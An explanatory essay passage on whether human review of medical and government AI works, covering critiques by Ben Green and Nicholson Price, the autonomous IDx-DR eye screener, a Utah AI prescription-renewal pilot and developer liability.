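Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) made a broader case against such rules. It examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. It also argued that requiring a human reviewer makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and developers shift responsibility to the reviewer.

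Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. A hospital following this approach would have to measure its physicians' overrides, not just allow them. This is a much better test than requiring a human to be present, but it could keep a useful system out of use because its overseers perform badly. If the system alone is more accurate than its overseers, poor oversight is a reason to change their role, but not necessarily to reject the system.

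Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan who led the 2019 liability analysis, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. He writes that clinicians miss errors for several reasons, including lack of time, lack of training and automation bias. Some faults are also hard to see when treating a single patient. For example, one pneumonia algorithm performed well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's environment.

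Expert reviewers are also often unavailable. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price points out that a tool meant to replace an ophthalmologist's examination loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. Places with the fewest specialists would benefit most from such a tool but are least able to supervise it.

In the short term, Price proposes that hospitals specify what job they expect the clinician to do, because explaining a result kindly and checking whether it is correct require different skills. In the longer term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, in settings where little expertise is available. After approval, experts would check random samples of its work.

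For example, a developer could test a skin-cancer tool in clinics where nurses take the photographs and follow its instructions. If patients do well, the tool's safety doesn't depend on a dermatologist noticing its mistakes. If they do badly, regulators could approve the tool only for clinics that can provide a dermatologist. Such trials would show regulators how the AI performs alone, which many studies don't test, but the first ones would expose patients to errors that a specialist might have caught.

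Spot checks have the same limits as any audit, and small hospitals often lack the staff to run them. Price's plan therefore depends on someone else, such as the developer or a national body, paying for and performing the audits.

### Systems that already decide alone

IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, is the clearest example of a licensed AI system working without a specialist's review. The FDA authorised it in 2018, and it is now called LumineticsCore. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year.

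If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, such a system would miss about 13 of them and refer the other 87, along with about 84 healthy people, at the accuracy measured in the 900-person trial described earlier. Specialists would see about 171 patients instead of 1,000. They could correct the unnecessary referrals, but nobody would review the 13 missed cases until the next screening. The clinic accepts that risk in return for screening people who might otherwise not see a specialist at all.

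In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. A clinician had already chosen each drug, so the system only had to decide whether the patient should continue taking it. The system could refer uncertain cases to a physician.

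Under the announced plan, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acted alone in that class. If they found no errors, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%, assuming they recognised every error. An error rate that high might be acceptable for mistakes that cause little harm, but 250 cases are far too few to show that the system almost never renews a drug that could kill the patient.

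*Clinician in the AI Loop*, a post by Hardian Health, urges manufacturers to seek this kind of permission more often by gathering enough evidence to claim that clinicians can "rely" on an output instead of having to "review" it. It names Skin Analytics, which makes skin-cancer software, as a company that has already done so. Hardian Health advises companies on medical AI, so it has an interest in more of them making such claims.

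When an AI system works alone, no physician has approved the individual decision, which also changes who should pay for mistakes. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI for the Utah pilot. A developer that pays for its system's errors has a reason to reduce them and, unlike a physician reviewing one case at a time, can change the system.
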